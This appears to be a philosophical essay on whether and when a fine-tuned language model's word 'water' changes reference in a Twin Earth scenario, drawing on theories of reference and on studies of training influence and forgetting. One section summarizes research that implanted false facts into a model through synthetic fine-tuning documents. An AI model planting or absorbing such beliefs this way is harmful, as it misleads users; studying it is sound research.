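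A closer match would be to find which training text did most to make the model produce "water" in a given output, and then trace that text to its writers and the liquid they called "water". There might then be no single date on which the word's reference changed. Early in fine-tuning, "water" could refer to XYZ in an answer about a flood that only the Twin Earth corpus reports, but still refer to H2O in an answer about boiling an egg. Testing this would require measuring each corpus's influence on an output. It would also require a reason to think that influence on which word the model produces determines what the word refers to. Devitt's theory gives such a reason only for speakers whose thoughts are already about things.

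### Producers and consumers

In his later *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), Evans attributed the information to the community instead of the individual. On this version, each name belongs to a naming practice, which includes a body of information that the community associates with the thing named. Producers in the practice can recognize the thing and deal with it directly, so they can add information. Consumers use the name by drawing on what producers have supplied. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle", and their use of it is no less legitimate for that. Grindrod (2024) applies this version to language models in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*.

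Grindrod thinks models are only ever consumers. He cites, as part of his evidence that they have stored the relevant information, tests in which pretrained models sort names in a sentence into people, places and organizations with some success. He concludes that models' words refer, though it is people who keep words connected to the world.

In these terms, Oscar is a producer in Earth's practice with "water" before he moves. He becomes a producer in Twin Earth's practice as he learns his way around and his neighbors come to rely on what he tells them. Each practice keeps its referent, but the referent of Oscar's word changes once he has joined the new practice.

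The model can't become a producer in any practice, so it would have to switch by becoming a consumer in a different one. After fine-tuning, it has stored information from both practices, most of it the same. Evans required speakers to show that they intend to take part in one particular practice, mainly to deal with names that have more than one bearer. Grindrod considers a version without the intention, so he needs another way to determine which practice an utterance belongs to. He suggests that what happens after the utterance could determine this. Without some such addition, we can't use this theory to date the model's switch.

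### Specimens that set the standard

Heal bases her suggestion about samples on Putnam's account of kind words. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thinks people can use these words as they do only because they remember particular specimens and can generally recognize them again. The switch is complete once remembered specimens from the new planet serve as the standard for the word.

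Under this condition, the date when Oscar's word changes reference doesn't depend on how much he has learned. He might spend a year in a locked room reading about Twin Earth's rivers and still judge every liquid against the lake he grew up beside, or he might move into a house by a new lake and within weeks treat that lake as his clearest example of water. The condition leaves open how to tell which specimens he is using as the standard at a given moment, since he would accept both lakes as water.

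Read strictly, the condition excludes the model. It has no specimens and can't recognize one, so its "water" never had a standard from Earth that a new one could replace. On a looser reading, text could supply the specimens, and perhaps the Thames and the Atlantic can be the model's standards because it has encountered many sentences about them. But "Thames" has two chains too, so we would need to know which river the model's "Thames" refers to before we could use it to find out which liquid its "water" refers to. The model can't escape this circle by pointing at the river, as Oscar can.

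We could also say that the model's standards come from the writers, who do have specimens. This fits Putnam's idea that ordinary speakers can rely on experts to tell gold from other metals. But it has the same problem as Koch's formula, because Earth and Twin Earth writers have different standard specimens and the model has relied on both groups.

### What training selects for

Another group of theories ties content to what a state is supposed to do. A frog that shoots its tongue at a speck of dirt has made a mistake, because its visual system's function is to help it catch flies. On these theories, a state gets its function from its history, and that function determines what counts as an error.

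In Fred Dretske's early version, an internal state gets its meaning during a learning period. Training shapes the learner until the state reliably indicates that a certain condition holds, and the state then means that condition. After the period ends, the state keeps its meaning and can occur in error. Oscar learned "water" as a child on Earth. Nobody on Twin Earth will correct his use of the word, so he never has a second learning period, and he is wrong whenever he calls the liquid there "water". The theory therefore conflicts with the usual verdict. Dretske could avoid this by saying that Oscar never stops learning, but he would then need another way to distinguish mistakes from further learning. Jerry Fodor objected that there is no principled way to make that distinction.

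This theory fits a training run better than a childhood, because a model's parameters change during training and normally stay fixed afterwards. If fine-tuning counts as a second learning period, the state behind the model's "water" could acquire a new meaning during it, and the switch would be complete when fine-tuning ends. None of the other theories dates the switch as precisely. However, this account assumes that next-token training can make a state indicate a liquid, although the procedure checks only whether the model predicted the right word.

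Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, take up this difficulty. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, summarizes their two conditions. An internal state refers to something in the world only if:

1. It stands in an appropriate causal and informational relation to that thing.
2. It has a history of selection that gives it the function of carrying that information.

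As Grindrod reports, they think a model can meet the first condition through text, since a living person's connection to Aristotle also runs entirely through texts and testimony. The second is harder to meet. Patrick Butlin had argued in 2021 that predicting missing words is a task about words and their relations to each other, a position he has since modified. Coelho Mollo and Millière seem to share the worry about models that have had only pretraining. They suggest three ways in which a model might still acquire a function that involves the world:

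- People can rate its answers for truth, and developers can then fine-tune it toward the answers that people rated true.
- A prompt that contains a worked example can set a standard of correctness for the task at hand.
- Training text on a narrow subject, such as records of a game, can allow a model to work out what counts as correct there.

Grindrod doubts that fine-tuning can make this difference, because pretraining explains most of what makes these models impressive. Without fine-tuning, GPT-3 did better than earlier fine-tuned models on a range of language tasks. He finds it odd that a comparatively marginal procedure should decide whether a system's states are about anything. He agrees with Butlin about pretraining, and supports the point with an example in which developers train a model on a rich artificial language whose expressions stand for nothing. The model would presumably still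 predict the next token very well, so success at prediction doesn't require a function that involves the world.

The example about the artificial language is the stronger of the two arguments. The marginal role of fine-tuning may explain why people were already asking whether pretrained models mean anything, but it doesn't answer their question. On Kripke's view, a naming ceremony fixes what a child's name refers to, even though it is brief and contributes nothing to her later achievements. A small step in training could in principle be just as important.

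For the switching case, the kind of fine-tuning matters more than the amount. Fine-tuning on the Twin Earth corpus is just more next-token prediction. If next-token prediction didn't give any of the model's internal states the function of carrying information about H2O during pretraining, it doesn't give any of them the function of carrying information about XYZ during fine-tuning. On these grounds, the states don't switch reference, because they never referred to either liquid.

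Suppose instead that developers pretrain a model on Earth text and then have people on Twin Earth rate its statements about water for truth, checking them against XYZ. If Coelho Mollo and Millière are right about feedback, these ratings may give the model its first function involving a liquid, and that liquid is XYZ. Its "water" would go from referring to nothing to referring to XYZ, even though almost everything it can say about water came from text about H2O. Grindrod's sense that something is odd seems more convincing in this case than in the one he discusses, because a short round of ratings would settle both whether the word refers and which liquid it refers to.

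Grindrod prefers to look for functions in words instead of in the model's states. He draws on Ruth Millikan, who treats a word as something people keep reproducing because it helps speakers and hearers coordinate. This lineage gives the word its function, which the word can keep even when a particular use fails to perform it. If an ant traces a word in the sand, the marks aren't part of the lineage, because the word's usefulness doesn't help explain them. Grindrod argues that the word's usefulness does help explain a model's output, since pretraining makes the model sensitive to the factors that led people to use the word where they did.

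On Millikan's view, when Oscar first says "water" on Twin Earth, the word belongs to a lineage that survived because it helped people on Earth deal with H2O. The longer he stays, the more his use of the word is due to its success with his new neighbors, and it succeeds with them because it helps people deal with XYZ. The word's reference depends on which successes explain his present use, so it changes gradually.

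The model's switch could be gradual for the same reason. After fine-tuning, the word appears in its output partly because it was useful on Earth and partly because it was useful on Twin Earth. Grindrod's point about sensitivity doesn't help us decide between these explanations. The factors that lead someone to write "water" in a given sentence look the same on both planets, so a model could be perfectly sensitive to them without being more sensitive to one liquid than to the other. We would have to compare how much of the word's use each lineage explains, which again requires a measure of influence. Still, this account has an advantage over Coelho Mollo and Millière's. It can at least describe a switch from H2O to XYZ even if next-token prediction gives the model's own states no function, because the two lineages exist either way.

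### Whether later training can change earlier reference

Temporal externalists hold that what a word applies to at one time can depend partly on how people use it later, whereas the theories above appeal only to the past. *Do Semantics Properties Involve the Future?* criticizes the view and sets out its best-known example, which Henry Jackman adapted from Mark Wilson. A tribe on an isolated island calls birds "aves". The islanders have never seen anything else fly, and they believe that only aves fly and that all aves are alive. In one version, an islander named Edwin sees an aircraft overhead and calls it an ave. When it lands, he finds that it isn't alive and concludes that some aves aren't living things. He takes himself to have always meant *flying thing*. In the other version, the aircraft crashes before he sees it, and he takes it for a kind of house. He goes on thinking that only aves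 fly, and he takes himself to have always meant *bird*.

Edwin uses the word the same way in both versions until the aircraft arrives. Temporal externalists accept what he says about himself in each version, so they conclude that what the word applied to when he used it earlier depended on what happened later.

*Do Semantics Properties Involve the Future?* objects that this requires a hidden, stable belief that already covers future events. Jussi Haukioja defends the view by requiring only that the speaker be disposed to re-evaluate her use of the word if she learns how her community later uses it. The objection is that such a disposition needs the same hidden belief to guide it. I don't think a temporal externalist has to accept that. A speaker can be ready to go along with whatever her community decides without any belief about what that will be, just as Oscar can talk about whatever is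 in the lakes without knowing its chemistry.

Suppose the model told a user on Earth that water expands when it freezes, and developers later fine-tuned it on the Twin Earth corpus. Edwin's case gives a temporal externalist only weak support for thinking that the earlier sentence was about XYZ all along. Edwin's use of "ave" left open whether the word applied to aircraft, but externalists about "water" hold that use on Earth had already settled that the word did not apply to XYZ, which no one there had encountered.

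Copying makes the idea harder still to defend. Developers can save the parameters from before fine-tuning, then train one copy on Twin Earth text and another on more Earth text. The two copies' later uses of "water" support different liquids as the referent in the old sentence. A temporal externalist could answer that the relevant later use is the community's, and that no training run changes how people on Earth use "water". This answer is sensible, and it means fine-tuning has no effect on what the earlier output referred to.

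It is more plausible that later events matter when the past leaves the reference unsettled, as it may for an output from halfway through fine-tuning. In *The Vagaries of Reference*, Michaelson defends the causal theory against the Madagascar case by treating the utterance of a name as an event. He argues that such utterances, like other events, have some features that become clear only in retrospect. Grindrod has this proposal in mind when he suggests that later discourse could settle which practice a model's word belongs to. If a reader on Twin Earth tries the model's advice about water at her own sink and writes back with the result, the exchange as a whole is about XYZ.

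A user's first message may be enough to change what a word refers to. Koch notes that a chatbot could in principle inherit a name's reference from a user who types it, though only for that conversation if the developers don't train on the chat. On that view, even a model that had never seen the Twin Earth corpus could refer to XYZ when answering someone who lived on Twin Earth. Because the reference would come from the conversation, it wouldn't be evidence that fine-tuning had changed what the word refers to.

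The table gives each theory's condition for reference to XYZ and the result for a fine-tuned model. Except where the table mentions ratings, the fine-tuning consists only of next-token prediction.

| Theory | Condition | Verdict on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Evans's dominant source, with word statistics as information | XYZ is the dominant causal source of the information associated with "water" | No switch if both corpora use the word alike and the second adds no news; otherwise a gradual switch is possible |
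| Cappelen and Dever's version | XYZ is the dominant source of the training input, where dominance depends partly on interpreters' interests | Depends on who uses the model, and could change after training |
| Devitt's multiple grounding | XYZ grounds the thoughts that dispose the speaker to use the word | Gradual at best, and possibly at different times for different prompts |
| Evans's naming practices | The speaker takes part in a practice whose producers deal with XYZ | A consumer of both practices, with no date unless something besides stored information selects one |
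| Heal's reading of Putnam | Remembered specimens of XYZ set the standard for the word | No switch, unless the writers' specimens count as the model's |
| Dretske's learning period | The state came to indicate XYZ during learning | Complete when fine-tuning ends, if predicting words can teach a state to indicate a liquid |
| Coelho Mollo and Millière's two conditions | The state carries information about XYZ, and selection gave it that function | No switch from next-token prediction; ratings by people on Twin Earth might give the word its first referent |
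| Millikan's lineages | The word's usefulness in dealing with XYZ explains its present use | Gradual, as Twin Earth uses explain more of the output |
| Temporal externalism | Later use settles what earlier use left open | No effect on outputs from before fine-tuning; a possible effect on outputs from partway through |

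## How much of a word's use comes from each corpus

On several of the theories that allow an unintended switch, the result depends on how much each corpus contributes to the model's use of "water". These include Evans's theory, which appeals to a dominant source, and the version of Devitt's that traces each output to the text behind it. Oscar could tell us where he picked up some of his beliefs about water, but a single document slightly changes a great many of a model's weights, so no weight comes from one planet's text alone.

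We therefore need to define "dominant source" before we can apply it to a set of weights. We could define it by the amount of text from each planet, or by how much each planet's text contributes to the weights' current values. These two measures can give very different results. We invented the examples that compare them here, including the corpus sizes and rates.

### Counting text

Suppose developers pretrain a model on 10 trillion tokens of Earth text and fine-tune it on 1 billion tokens from Twin Earth. The second corpus is about 0.01% of the total. If a word's reference depends on which corpus is larger, "water" still refers to H2O after fine-tuning, and will until the model has trained on roughly another 10 trillion tokens from Twin Earth. By the same rule, if Oscar moved to Twin Earth at forty, his word "water" would refer to H2O until he was eighty. Most externalists have a much shorter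 period in mind.

The total may also be the wrong thing to count. Grindrod, Porter and Hansen (2024), in *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning*, built very simple models to see how added text changes the way a model represents a word. For the first, they counted which words occur within ten words of each other in Gertrude Stein's novel *The Making of Americans*, which is about 522,000 words long. Two words are close in this model if they tend to occur near the same words. Then they added a Hemingway story of about 1,500 words and counted again.

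Adding Hemingway's story lengthened the text by only 0.3%, but it changed the words closest to "glass" almost completely. They were "chandeliers" and "prisms" in Stein's novel alone, and "saucer" and "waiter" once the story was included. "Glass" occurs twice in the novel and five times in the story, so the story supplied 71% of the occurrences. "Know" occurs 1,405 times in the novel and three times in the story, and its closest words and their order did not change.

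A larger version gave a similar result. Grindrod and colleagues trained one model on 143 million words of Wikipedia and another on the same articles plus the whole *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, which made the corpus about 15% larger. The neighbors of "atomism", with 9 occurrences in the Wikipedia articles and 662 in the encyclopedia, changed noticeably. Those of "can" hardly changed. (They warn that this kind of model starts from random values, so some of the variation is chance.)

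For these models, the share of a word's occurrences that comes from Twin Earth is a better guide than Twin Earth's share of all text. "Water" is common on both planets, so its Twin Earth share would still be around 0.01%. A rare word's share could be much higher. If the name of an obscure mineral appeared nine times in the Earth corpus and 662 times in the Twin Earth corpus, it would switch reference even on a theory that counted tokens.

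But the neighbors of "glass" changed because Hemingway used the word differently, for something people drink from. The Twin Earth writers used "water" with the same surrounding words as the Earth writers did. Grindrod and colleagues acknowledge that a word's meaning might depend on something other than its distribution in text, but set that possibility aside. An externalist about "water" can't set it aside, because the word's distribution is the same on both planets.

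### Following one parameter

The toy models also leave out the order of training. Grindrod and colleagues used the combined text to build each one from scratch, whereas our model is trained on one corpus and then the other. We can see why order matters by looking at a single training step.

The procedure first measures how badly the model predicted some text. If the model gave probability *p* to the token that came next, the loss for that token is −log *p*. This is about 0.7 if *p* was one half and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. The loss for a whole passage, as *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) defines it, is the average over its tokens. The procedure then works out the gradient, which is a list with one number for each weight, giving how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased. Finally, it moves each weight a little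 in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate is a small number that the developers choose.

Now imagine a model with just one weight, *x*. Pretraining has left it at *x*(0), and the new text favors the value *t*. If the loss is half the squared distance between *x* and *t*, the gradient is *x* − *t*. With learning rate *a*, each step gives:

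*x*(*n*+1) = *x*(*n*) − *a*(*x*(*n*) − *t*) = (1 − *a*)*x*(*n*) + *a*·*t*

Repeating this *n* times gives:

*x*(*n*) = (1 − *a*)^*n* · *x*(0) + [1 − (1 − *a*)^*n*] · *t*

The weight's value is a mixture of its pretrained value and the value that training on the new text moves it toward. We can call the pretrained value's share after *n* steps, (1 − *a*)^*n*, the Earth share. It falls below half after 69 steps if *a* is 0.01, and after about 69,300 steps if *a* is 0.00001.

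If each step uses a million tokens, the billion tokens of Twin Earth text last for 1,000 steps. At the end, the Earth share is about 0.004% at the fast rate and 99% at the slow one. By token count, it would be 99.99% in both cases.

Even without one weight for each association, a real model's associations with a word can change at different speeds, because the new text involves some of them often and others hardly at all. If reference followed influence share, "water" might switch early in sentences about kettles and late, or never, in sentences about baptism. Anyone who wants a single date for the word's switch would have to say how to combine these contexts. One could average them, but it isn't obvious why kettles and baptism should count equally.

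The same kind of formula applies to language models trained with AdamW, a common training procedure that also shrinks every weight slightly at each step. This shrinking is called weight decay. Wang and Aitchison showed in *How to set AdamW's weight decay* (2024) that the resulting weights are a moving average of all the updates so far, in which recent updates count for more. Here *a* is the learning rate multiplied by the weight decay. *Power Lines* (2025) gives the coefficient of any one update, which is its own *a* multiplied by (1 − *a*) for every later step. *Straight to Zero* (2025) reports that weight decay is typically 0.1. With a learning rate of 0.0001, for example, *a* is 0.00001, the slow rate in the one-weight example.

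Learning rates change during training, and *Straight to Zero* stresses that an update's contribution depends on the whole schedule of rates. This is awkward for a theory based on influence share, because two companies could use the same two corpora with different learning rates and end up with models whose "water" refers to different liquids. A defender could answer that Evans's theory lets the date of Oscar's switch depend on how fast his memories of Earth fade, and that this speed depends on his brain, which has no more to do with liquids than a learning rate does.

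Experiments confirm that the timing of a text in training changes its effect on the model. In *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025) measured the loss of finished models on each batch of their training text, in its original order. The batches were random samples of the same mixture, so the loss curve would be flat if a model retained them all equally. In a study of 600 such curves, from models with 111 million to 3.9 billion parameters, the models predicted early batches about as well as text they had never been trained on, and did better on batches from particular later stretches of training.

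They then trained a 610-million-parameter model ten times on 50 billion tokens, placing 5 billion tokens of code-heavy text in a different tenth of the run each time. Although the amount of code-heavy text was always the same, the final models differed in how well they predicted code. They did best when that text came where the curve was lowest. When the learning rate dropped sharply after 70% of the run, the curve's lowest point came before the drop, so the latest text doesn't always have the most influence.

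Bergsma and colleagues caution that a large coefficient in the moving average doesn't guarantee a large effect, because later training can move the other weights so far that an early correction no longer helps. The same caution applies to the one-weight example. The Earth share measures how much of the old value is in the mixture, which is only a rough guide to how that value will affect the model's behavior.

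### When the new text teaches the model nothing

A model predicts the Twin Earth corpus perfectly when its probabilities match the corpus's frequencies. For example, if "water" follows a certain stretch of text 30% of the time in that corpus, the model gives it a probability of 30%. If the model already predicts this well, the pushes on its score for "water" cancel out, and a short derivation shows that the pushes on every weight do too.

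Before it assigns probabilities, the model computes a score *z* for every token it might produce, and it turns the scores into probabilities like this:

*p*(*k*) = e^*z*(*k*) / Σ e^*z*(*j*), with the sum over all tokens *j*

If token *y* comes next, the loss is −log *p*(*y*). Its derivative with respect to the score of token *k* is *p*(*k*) − 1 if *k* is the token that came next, and *p*(*k*) if it isn't. Let *q*(*k*) be how often *k* comes next in the new corpus after the same stretch of text. The average derivative is then:

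*q*(*k*)·(*p*(*k*) − 1) + (1 − *q*(*k*))·*p*(*k*) = *p*(*k*) − *q*(*k*)

When the model predicts perfectly, *p*(*k*) equals *q*(*k*) for every token, so the average is zero. The weights affect the loss only through the scores, so the average gradient for every weight is zero too. Individual steps still move the weights, but in no consistent direction, because any one batch will contain "water" slightly too often or too rarely by chance.

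Fine-tuning therefore gives the word a second causal history but leaves the model's weights roughly unchanged. In the one-weight example, *t* equals *x*(0) and *x* never changes. But the Earth share doesn't depend on *t*, so it still falls below half after 69 fast steps. Deleting those steps would leave the weight's value exactly the same. Twin Earth therefore has most of the influence on the weight if "influence" means a share in the mixture, but none if it means a difference made to the result.

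Cappelen and Dever's theory still allows a switch, because it counts text even if it changed nothing. Koch's formula would also allow one if it had a rule for weighing the two groups of writers. Someone who follows Dretske could call fine-tuning a second learning period, though a strange one, since the model learns nothing in it. If the source of an output must make a difference to that output, no switch occurs, because the model would have given the same answers without the Twin Earth text.

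In the pure case, the new text doesn't even sustain the model's use of "water". Oscar's daily life sustains his belief that water is wet, because he might forget things he never used. But weights stored on a disk don't fade, so text can sustain a model's disposition only if something else would otherwise damage it. The two obvious threats during fine-tuning are weight decay, which would slowly spoil the predictions if no text corrected them, and the rest of the new corpus, if it covers subjects that the model still has to learn.

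Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, show that familiar text can prevent such damage. They trained a tiny model to add numbers, reverse digits, sort digits and add modulo 1000, one task after another. Its accuracy on the earlier tasks collapsed as it learned each new one. When they repeated the training and mixed in examples of the old tasks, which the model generated before each new task, it forgot nothing. They also prove that the next-token loss on a model's own text is lowest when its predictions stay the same, which is the zero-gradient case again.

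A model can keep a habit because of text that contains nothing new to it. The Twin Earth corpus might teach the model an unfamiliar subject while its ordinary sentences about water keep the model's old use of the word from fading. Without those sentences, the model would use "water" differently, which seems enough to make them part of the source of its present use, even though the model learned the word from other text.

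One objection is that if sustaining text counts as a source, the model is partly the source of its own information about water, since it wrote the sustaining text in these experiments. Marek and colleagues found that this text worked as well as real pretraining text. The objection's conclusion is less absurd than it sounds, because the model's sentences about water still trace back to H2O. Similarly, someone who rereads her notes on a battle maintains her knowledge of it, and that knowledge is still about the battle because the notes derive from books about it. Sentences from Twin Earth would hold the weights in place equally well, but they would trace back to XYZ.

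Externalists who want Oscar's word to switch reference within a few years have another reason to count sustaining causes. If they don't, the word may keep referring to H2O for decades.

### What survives fine-tuning

Real corpora never match perfectly, and ordinary fine-tuning changes a model a good deal. Marek and colleagues pretrained a model with 205 million parameters on 30 billion tokens of general educational text, then fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens of mathematics, repeated several times. The mathematics was about 0.03% of the distinct text, but the model became noticeably worse at predicting the general text. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) likewise notes that a fine-tuning set orders of magnitude smaller than the pretraining corpus can significantly worsen a model's performance on the old material. Mixing a small percentage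 of the old text into the fine-tuning data reduces this effect.

Marek and colleagues pretrained small models on English, then fine-tuned them on Spanish at different learning rates until they all predicted Spanish equally well. At low rates, the number of steps needed was inversely proportional to the rate, much as in the one-weight example. Lower rates also caused less forgetting, up to a point, so two models can reach the same skill in the new language but retain different amounts of the old one.

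Spare capacity also matters. One experiment compared two models with 6 million parameters each, one pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter and the other on about 17,000. With a penalty for changing its old predictions, the first could improve its Spanish without losing English. The second had little spare capacity and had to give up some English for any Spanish it gained. A large model with room to spare might therefore learn Twin Earth's news and keep everything it learned from Earth. That would not settle whether it had two concepts of water.

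A model can perform poorly after fine-tuning and still have the old ability. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) cites a 2024 finding by Kotha and colleagues that fine-tuning skews which task the model infers from a prompt rather than erasing what it can do. An Earth habit may therefore be missing from a model's answers but still present in its weights.

Forgetting is an unreliable sign that a word's reference has switched. If the corpora have the same patterns, the model forgets nothing, yet on some theories its word switches anyway. And if fine-tuning on chess records left a model unable to say anything sensible about water, its word "water" would be no closer to referring to XYZ.

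### Facts that fine-tuning implants

Some researchers have fine-tuned models on text that contradicts what the models learned earlier. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried this with 24 false facts, one at a time. For each, they had a language model write roughly 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, set in a world where the fact was true. They added the same number of ordinary web pages and fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on the mixture with a next-token loss.

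One of the false facts was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The fine-tuned models usually relied on the implanted facts even in tasks where they mattered only indirectly, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance costs. They also mostly kept to these facts when told in a prompt that they had just been fine-tuned on something false, and through four rounds of argument with another model. Giving a second model more time to reason made almost no difference.

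The exceptions were facts that clash with basic knowledge. A model fine-tuned on documents about an inverse cube law of gravity used that law to solve physics problems, but correctly identified it as false when asked to critique a text that stated it. The model's use of "gravity" therefore followed the new documents in one kind of task and the old ones in another.

Slocum and colleagues also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell true statements from false ones using the model's internal activity. These probes mostly classified the implanted facts as true. In a stricter test on a smaller model, they trained probes to separate implanted falsehoods from truths using any difference between them, and these succeeded for all but the most plausible falsehoods.

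Fine-tuning on fewer documents can evidently still change a model's answers about a subject, and the change can persist when the model is challenged. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tests a method that trains a model to accept facts supplied in its prompt. For comparison, it uses 25 models, each fine-tuned in a single pass over 10,000 documents about one false fact. Beliefs that depended on the prompt were easier to reverse by challenging them in conversation than beliefs from fine-tuning.

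Slocum and colleagues call these facts false because they assume that "cake" in the model's answers still refers to cakes. That is reasonable, since the documents came from another model, which learned the word from human text about the cakes people bake on Earth. But suppose people on another planet had written the same documents about a look-alike food that does need to be baked at 450°F. The training, the model's answers and the probe results would all be identical. An externalist would then have to ask whether the model had acquired a false belief about our cakes or a true one about their food. Robustness shows how firmly the model has adopted the new use of the word, but that use fits both descriptions equally well.

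### Old books and modern senses

Historical text is a closer match to the Twin Earth corpus, because real people wrote it about the things around them. In *Pretraining Language Models for Diachronic Linguistic Change Discovery*, Fittschen, Li and colleagues (2025) divided books from 1750 to 1940 into five periods, with 10 million tokens of training text from each. They fine-tuned a modern model, Llama3-8B, on each period separately. They also trained small models from scratch on the same text, so that these models would learn nothing from later writing.

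For the test, Fittschen and colleagues took example sentences from the *Oxford English Dictionary* that end, or nearly end, with a word in a particular sense, and generated each model's 100 most likely completions. The dictionary dates the first known use of each sense. If a model trained on text up to 1820 often completes sentences that need a sense from 1880 or 1950, they say that later knowledge has "leaked" into it. They divide the leakage by the model's success with older senses, so a model doesn't score badly just for being good at English.

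The fine-tuned models leaked much more than the ones trained from scratch. One sentence called for "pound" in a sense connected with cars. The model fine-tuned on text from 1750 to 1820, whose writers had never seen a car, ranked "pound" first, while the model trained from scratch gave it a very low probability. In another sentence, "silver" meant a silver medal, and both models did fairly well. Fittschen and colleagues attribute this to the word "gold" earlier in the sentence, which could make "silver" more likely even for a model that had not seen the later sense in training.

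Fine-tuning changes style more readily. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on about 2,000 passages from books published between 1905 and 1914. A program that estimates a text's date from its wording gave the model's output almost the same spread of dates as the real books. In a separate test, however, experts tried to identify which of four answers to a question came from a book of the period. They chose the real passage 56% of the time, the fine-tuned model's answer 30% of the time, and answers from two models without the fine-tuning the remaining 14%.

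Newer results fit this pattern. In *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark for how well models represent the past, fine-tuning on period text significantly improved the scores of a weak modern model, Qwen 2.5 7B. But on the tests that measure how much probability a model assigns to authentic answers, a model pretrained on nineteenth- and twentieth-century text did best in every category.

These studies suggest that a modest second corpus can change how a model writes long before it displaces what the model learned from the first. But they would be a poor guide to when "water" switches reference. Fittschen and colleagues can detect the modern sense of "pound" because it appears in different sentences from the older ones. If writers in 1800 had used "pound" in all the same sentences as modern writers, but for a different thing, the test would have found no leakage, whatever the word referred to.

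### Tracing an output to its training text

Perhaps we can skip these indirect signs and ask which documents were responsible for a given answer about water. Researchers call this training-data attribution. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes the aim of attribution as estimating how a model's output would change if a training example were removed or given a different weight. The direct way to measure this would be to retrain the model without each document in turn, but that would take far too much computation.

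A common shortcut uses influence functions. For a training document *d* and an output *o*, the score is:

influence = (gradient of the loss on *o*) · *H*⁻¹ · (gradient of the loss on *d*)

*H* describes how the loss curves around the final weights, and both gradients are evaluated at those weights. Ignoring *H*, the score is high when a small change to the weights that makes the document more predictable also makes the output more predictable.

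Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested whether such scores find the right documents. For each feature, such as a grammatical construction or the fact that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, they separated the training text that contained it from the rest. They trained one model on everything and another without that text, to check that the feature was learned from it. They then checked whether three versions of the method gave that text the highest scores. Their models trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. The top-scoring examples were relevant on average, but they often lacked the feature itself.

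The method also has theoretical problems. Its formula assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, which rarely happens. Sindlinger and colleagues also point out that removing one document at a time can miss the combined effect of a group. That is a serious gap for our purposes, since no single document makes "water" refer to anything. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* reports that plain word matching, a simpler method, does better than gradient methods on some benchmarks and worse on others.

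*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) suggests that attribution could help an auditor find out whether a model is generalizing from its fine-tuning data or falling back on pretraining. Its method retrieves the passages whose representations are most similar to the output. Suppose the Earth and Twin Earth corpora contain the same sentence about boiling an egg, letter for letter. The two copies are equally similar to anything the model says about eggs, so the method can't distinguish them. Influence functions also score them equally, because the score depends only on the document's characters and the final weights, which are the same for both.

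Methods that follow the course of training can distinguish between the copies, since the model's weights were different when it was trained on each one. The finished model may also keep some trace of the order. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned a small Llama model on six similar sets of facts about different named entities, in sequence. Probes of its internal activity could distinguish early entities from late ones about 90% of the time. But such a trace reflects when the model was trained on something, so a copy of the model fine-tuned on the Earth doubles would have the same trace, with no connection to XYZ.

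The developers can measure the effect of a whole corpus directly. They saved the model's weights before fine-tuning it on the Twin Earth text, so they can ask both versions about water and compare the answers. Any difference is due to the Twin Earth text. To measure the effect of the Earth text, they could train a new model on the Twin Earth text alone and compare it with the fine-tuned one. With only a billion tokens of training text, the new model would probably be much worse, and by this test Earth would be the dominant source.

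The test cannot identify a dominant corpus if the second is as large and as rich as the first. Either one would then be enough to produce the same use of "water", so removing either would leave that use unchanged. The developers could still tell which planet each file came from, but only from their records of where they got it.

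## One meaning replaced, two meanings kept, or a mixture

Even if we could measure how much each corpus contributes to the model's use of "water", we would still have to determine what happened to the old meaning. The word might now refer only to XYZ, have two separate meanings, H2O and XYZ, or have a single meaning that covers both liquids. Philosophers have described all three outcomes for Oscar, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, almost no externalist has discussed at length how to choose between them.

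### What may have happened to Oscar's word

On the replacement view, a concept of XYZ replaces Oscar's old concept of water. (A concept here is whatever a person uses to think about a kind of thing. Readers who doubt that models think can read "meaning" instead.) After decades on Twin Earth, he can no longer use the word "water" to think about H2O, even when he remembers swimming in it as a boy. *Externalism, metasemantic contextualism, and self-knowledge* (Jackman, 2015) lists Peter Ludlow, Anthony Brueckner, Sven Bernecker and Michael Tye among the view's defenders.

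On the addition view, Oscar keeps the old concept and acquires a second one under the same word, though he can't tell them apart. Which one he uses depends on the occasion. When he asks a waiter for water, he is thinking of XYZ, and when he talks about his childhood, he is thinking of H2O. Burge and John Gibbons defend this view. Burge, who calls it cohabitation, wrote in 1998 that it "was always the assumed case." In his best-known argument against Burge, Paul Boghossian assumes replacement, but he thought addition was the more interesting possibility.

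In *Externalism, Memory, and Self-Knowledge*, Kraay (2002) discusses whether a traveler's new concept replaces the old one or is added to it. Gibbons says it is easy to see how contact with a new substance could give someone a new concept, but not how it could take an old one away. Ludlow replies that externalists think our surroundings determine our thoughts, so once the surroundings change, the earlier contents "must surely fade out of the picture". Kraay points out that neither side offers empirical evidence. He prefers addition because replacement would leave the traveler unable to remember what he used to think.

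Ludlow's reply also relies on a stronger form of externalism than the Twin Earth story can support. In that story, Oscar and his double each spend their whole lives on one planet, so their past and present surroundings are the same. The replacement view depends on which surroundings matter when a person's past and present ones differ, but the story shows only that surroundings matter.

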